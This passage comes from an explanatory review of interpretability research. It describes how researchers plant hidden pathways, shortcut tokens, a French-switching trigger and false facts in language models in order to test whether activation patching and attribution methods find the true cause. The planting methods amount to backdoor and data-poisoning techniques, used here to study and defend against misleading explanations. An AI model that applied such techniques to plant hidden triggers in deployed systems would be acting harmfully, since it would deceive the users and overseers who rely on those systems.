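$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \varepsilon \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^*)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{output}}$ is small when patching gives the expected output and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. With small values of $\varepsilon$, patched states in a language model moved closer to natural ones without any loss of accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and patching still gave the expected output more than 99 per cent of the time. The learned directions also transferred better to classes not used in training. But the penalty reduces harmless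 and pernicious differences alike, and a small difference can still activate a hidden pathway.

To check for this problem, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the shift that each intervention causes with the natural variation between internal states, and with the shift at the next token position. The shifts at the two positions were similar, but their effects on the model's stated confidence were very different. This is good evidence that general disruption does not explain the result, but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, which might exist at one position and not at the other.

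### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural states can identify pernicious cases. They added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the models behaved as before. After each successful intervention, they switched the pathways off. If the success disappeared, it had depended on the wrong mechanism.

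On sentences like the one about the king, two distance measures from earlier work scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. The problem was worse when Liu and Chen used DAS to search for an intervention that works. When they trained it on models with the more easily detected pathways, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on these sentences relied mostly on a planted pathway. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5 per cent.

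These results show what can go wrong but not how often. To estimate the frequency, Liu and Chen returned to the unmodified models, forced later neurons to stay within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and checked whether the patch still had its effect. At most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring, but the check can miss misleading successes. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of them when the pathway pushed neurons out of their normal range, but at most 2.6 per cent when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

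### Planted words

Researchers have used the same idea to test scores for input text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, begin with a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score of all from one gradient method and the lowest from LIME. Nothing in the review shows which is right, so they planted a cause they knew:

1. Invent tokens that don't occur in the dataset and a rule that links them to a label. In one rule, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.
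2. Insert the tokens into copies of real texts, label the copies by the rule and add them to the training data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on texts where only the rule predicts the label. The first model should be nearly perfect and the second no better than chance.
5. Check whether an attribution method ranks the planted tokens highest.

The models passed the fourth step, with accuracies of at least 99.7 per cent and 50 per cent. Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from the two-token rules into ordinary texts, so that a token's presence would not mark a text as artificial. Some of the most popular versions of the attribution methods did poorly even on these simple rules, while one that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simple did remarkably well on BERT. Details such as the choice of reference input could change the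 results considerably.

A high score for a planted token still doesn't reveal the rule. For example, someone who sees two highlighted tokens can't tell whether their order matters. Bastings and colleagues chose rules about particular words partly because such rules are well suited to highlighting. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

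Scores for internal features can mislead similarly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with a planted trigger that makes them switch to French. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even though changing it doesn't control the switch.

When deleting words changes a model's output, the internal changes may also be hard to identify. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) added or deleted sentiment in sentences given to GPT-2 and tested whether attribution scores identified the internal features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the scores reached 0.792 for added sentiment and 0.520 for deleted words, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction after 77 per cent of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed think that a deletion changes many features slightly,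 and they warn against concluding that no feature matters because removing one has no effect. The attribution methods they compared also agreed with each other much more closely than with the measured effects of changing features.

### Planted facts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, planted facts in two versions of a model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. The planted fact is that Rihanna is a researcher in one version and that she is a lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good measure of faithfulness should score the matching explanation higher than the other one, and guessing would achieve this half the time.

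The study tested seven measures on two models. CC-SHAP, the measure closest to input attribution, computes SHAP scores for the input twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measures how similar the two sets are. Another measure paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. The table shows how often each measure gave the matching explanation the better score when the explanation came before the answer.

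| Task | CC-SHAP, Qwen | CC-SHAP, Gemma | Paraphrasing, Qwen | Paraphrasing, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 56% | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| Completing analogies | 32% | 94% | 56% | 51% |
| Counting objects | 54% | 51% | 61% | 58% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 49% | 54% | 51% | 54% |

Apart from the analogies, these results are all close to chance. Measures that damage the text more were less consistent. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked 82 per cent of the time for Qwen on the fact-checking task and 28 per cent for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that another measure, cutting the reasoning short, may partly test how a model reacts to unfamiliar text. Two measures scored near zero throughout, largely because they return only yes or no, so both explanations often get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

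How well the facts were planted limits what these results show. In the main experiments, the planted fact was a statement in the prompt, not a change to the model's weights. To check whether the planting had worked, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogies, so the 32 and 94 per cent figures are weak evidence about CC-SHAP. A model can also complete an analogy such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ..." in more than one way, because Paris is the capital of France or because it is a city there, so planting a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

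Even the fact-checking result is only indirect evidence about input scores. CC-SHAP could fail because the SHAP scores are wrong, or because an answer and a faithful explanation can depend on different words in the prompt.

### How ordinary the planted cases are

When experimenters plant a cause to test an attribution method, they must make it strong enough to be sure that the model uses it. Ordinary predictions often depend on many weak, overlapping clues, so a method that finds an invented token that fully determines the label may still do badly on a normal review. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses such an obvious cause is unlikely to do better with several subtle ones.

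In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) criticised earlier tests for using extreme cases and tried a more realistic one. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. With names in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points when a review contained the name associated with the opposite label. Even a rarer name that matched its label only 80 per cent of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

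Swapping a name shows that the name affects the label. To find out how, Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of activation patching that follows the effect from one component to the next. The first layer appeared to retrieve information about the name, which a few attention heads in late layers then used to push the output towards a label. They ran the model on reviews with a neutral name and patched in only this pathway's activity from runs with the name linked to negative reviews. This reproduced 57 per cent of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69 per cent on negative ones. Even though the experimenters had planted the cause themselves, the pathway they found did not account for the whole effect, and the rest must have reached the output by other routes.
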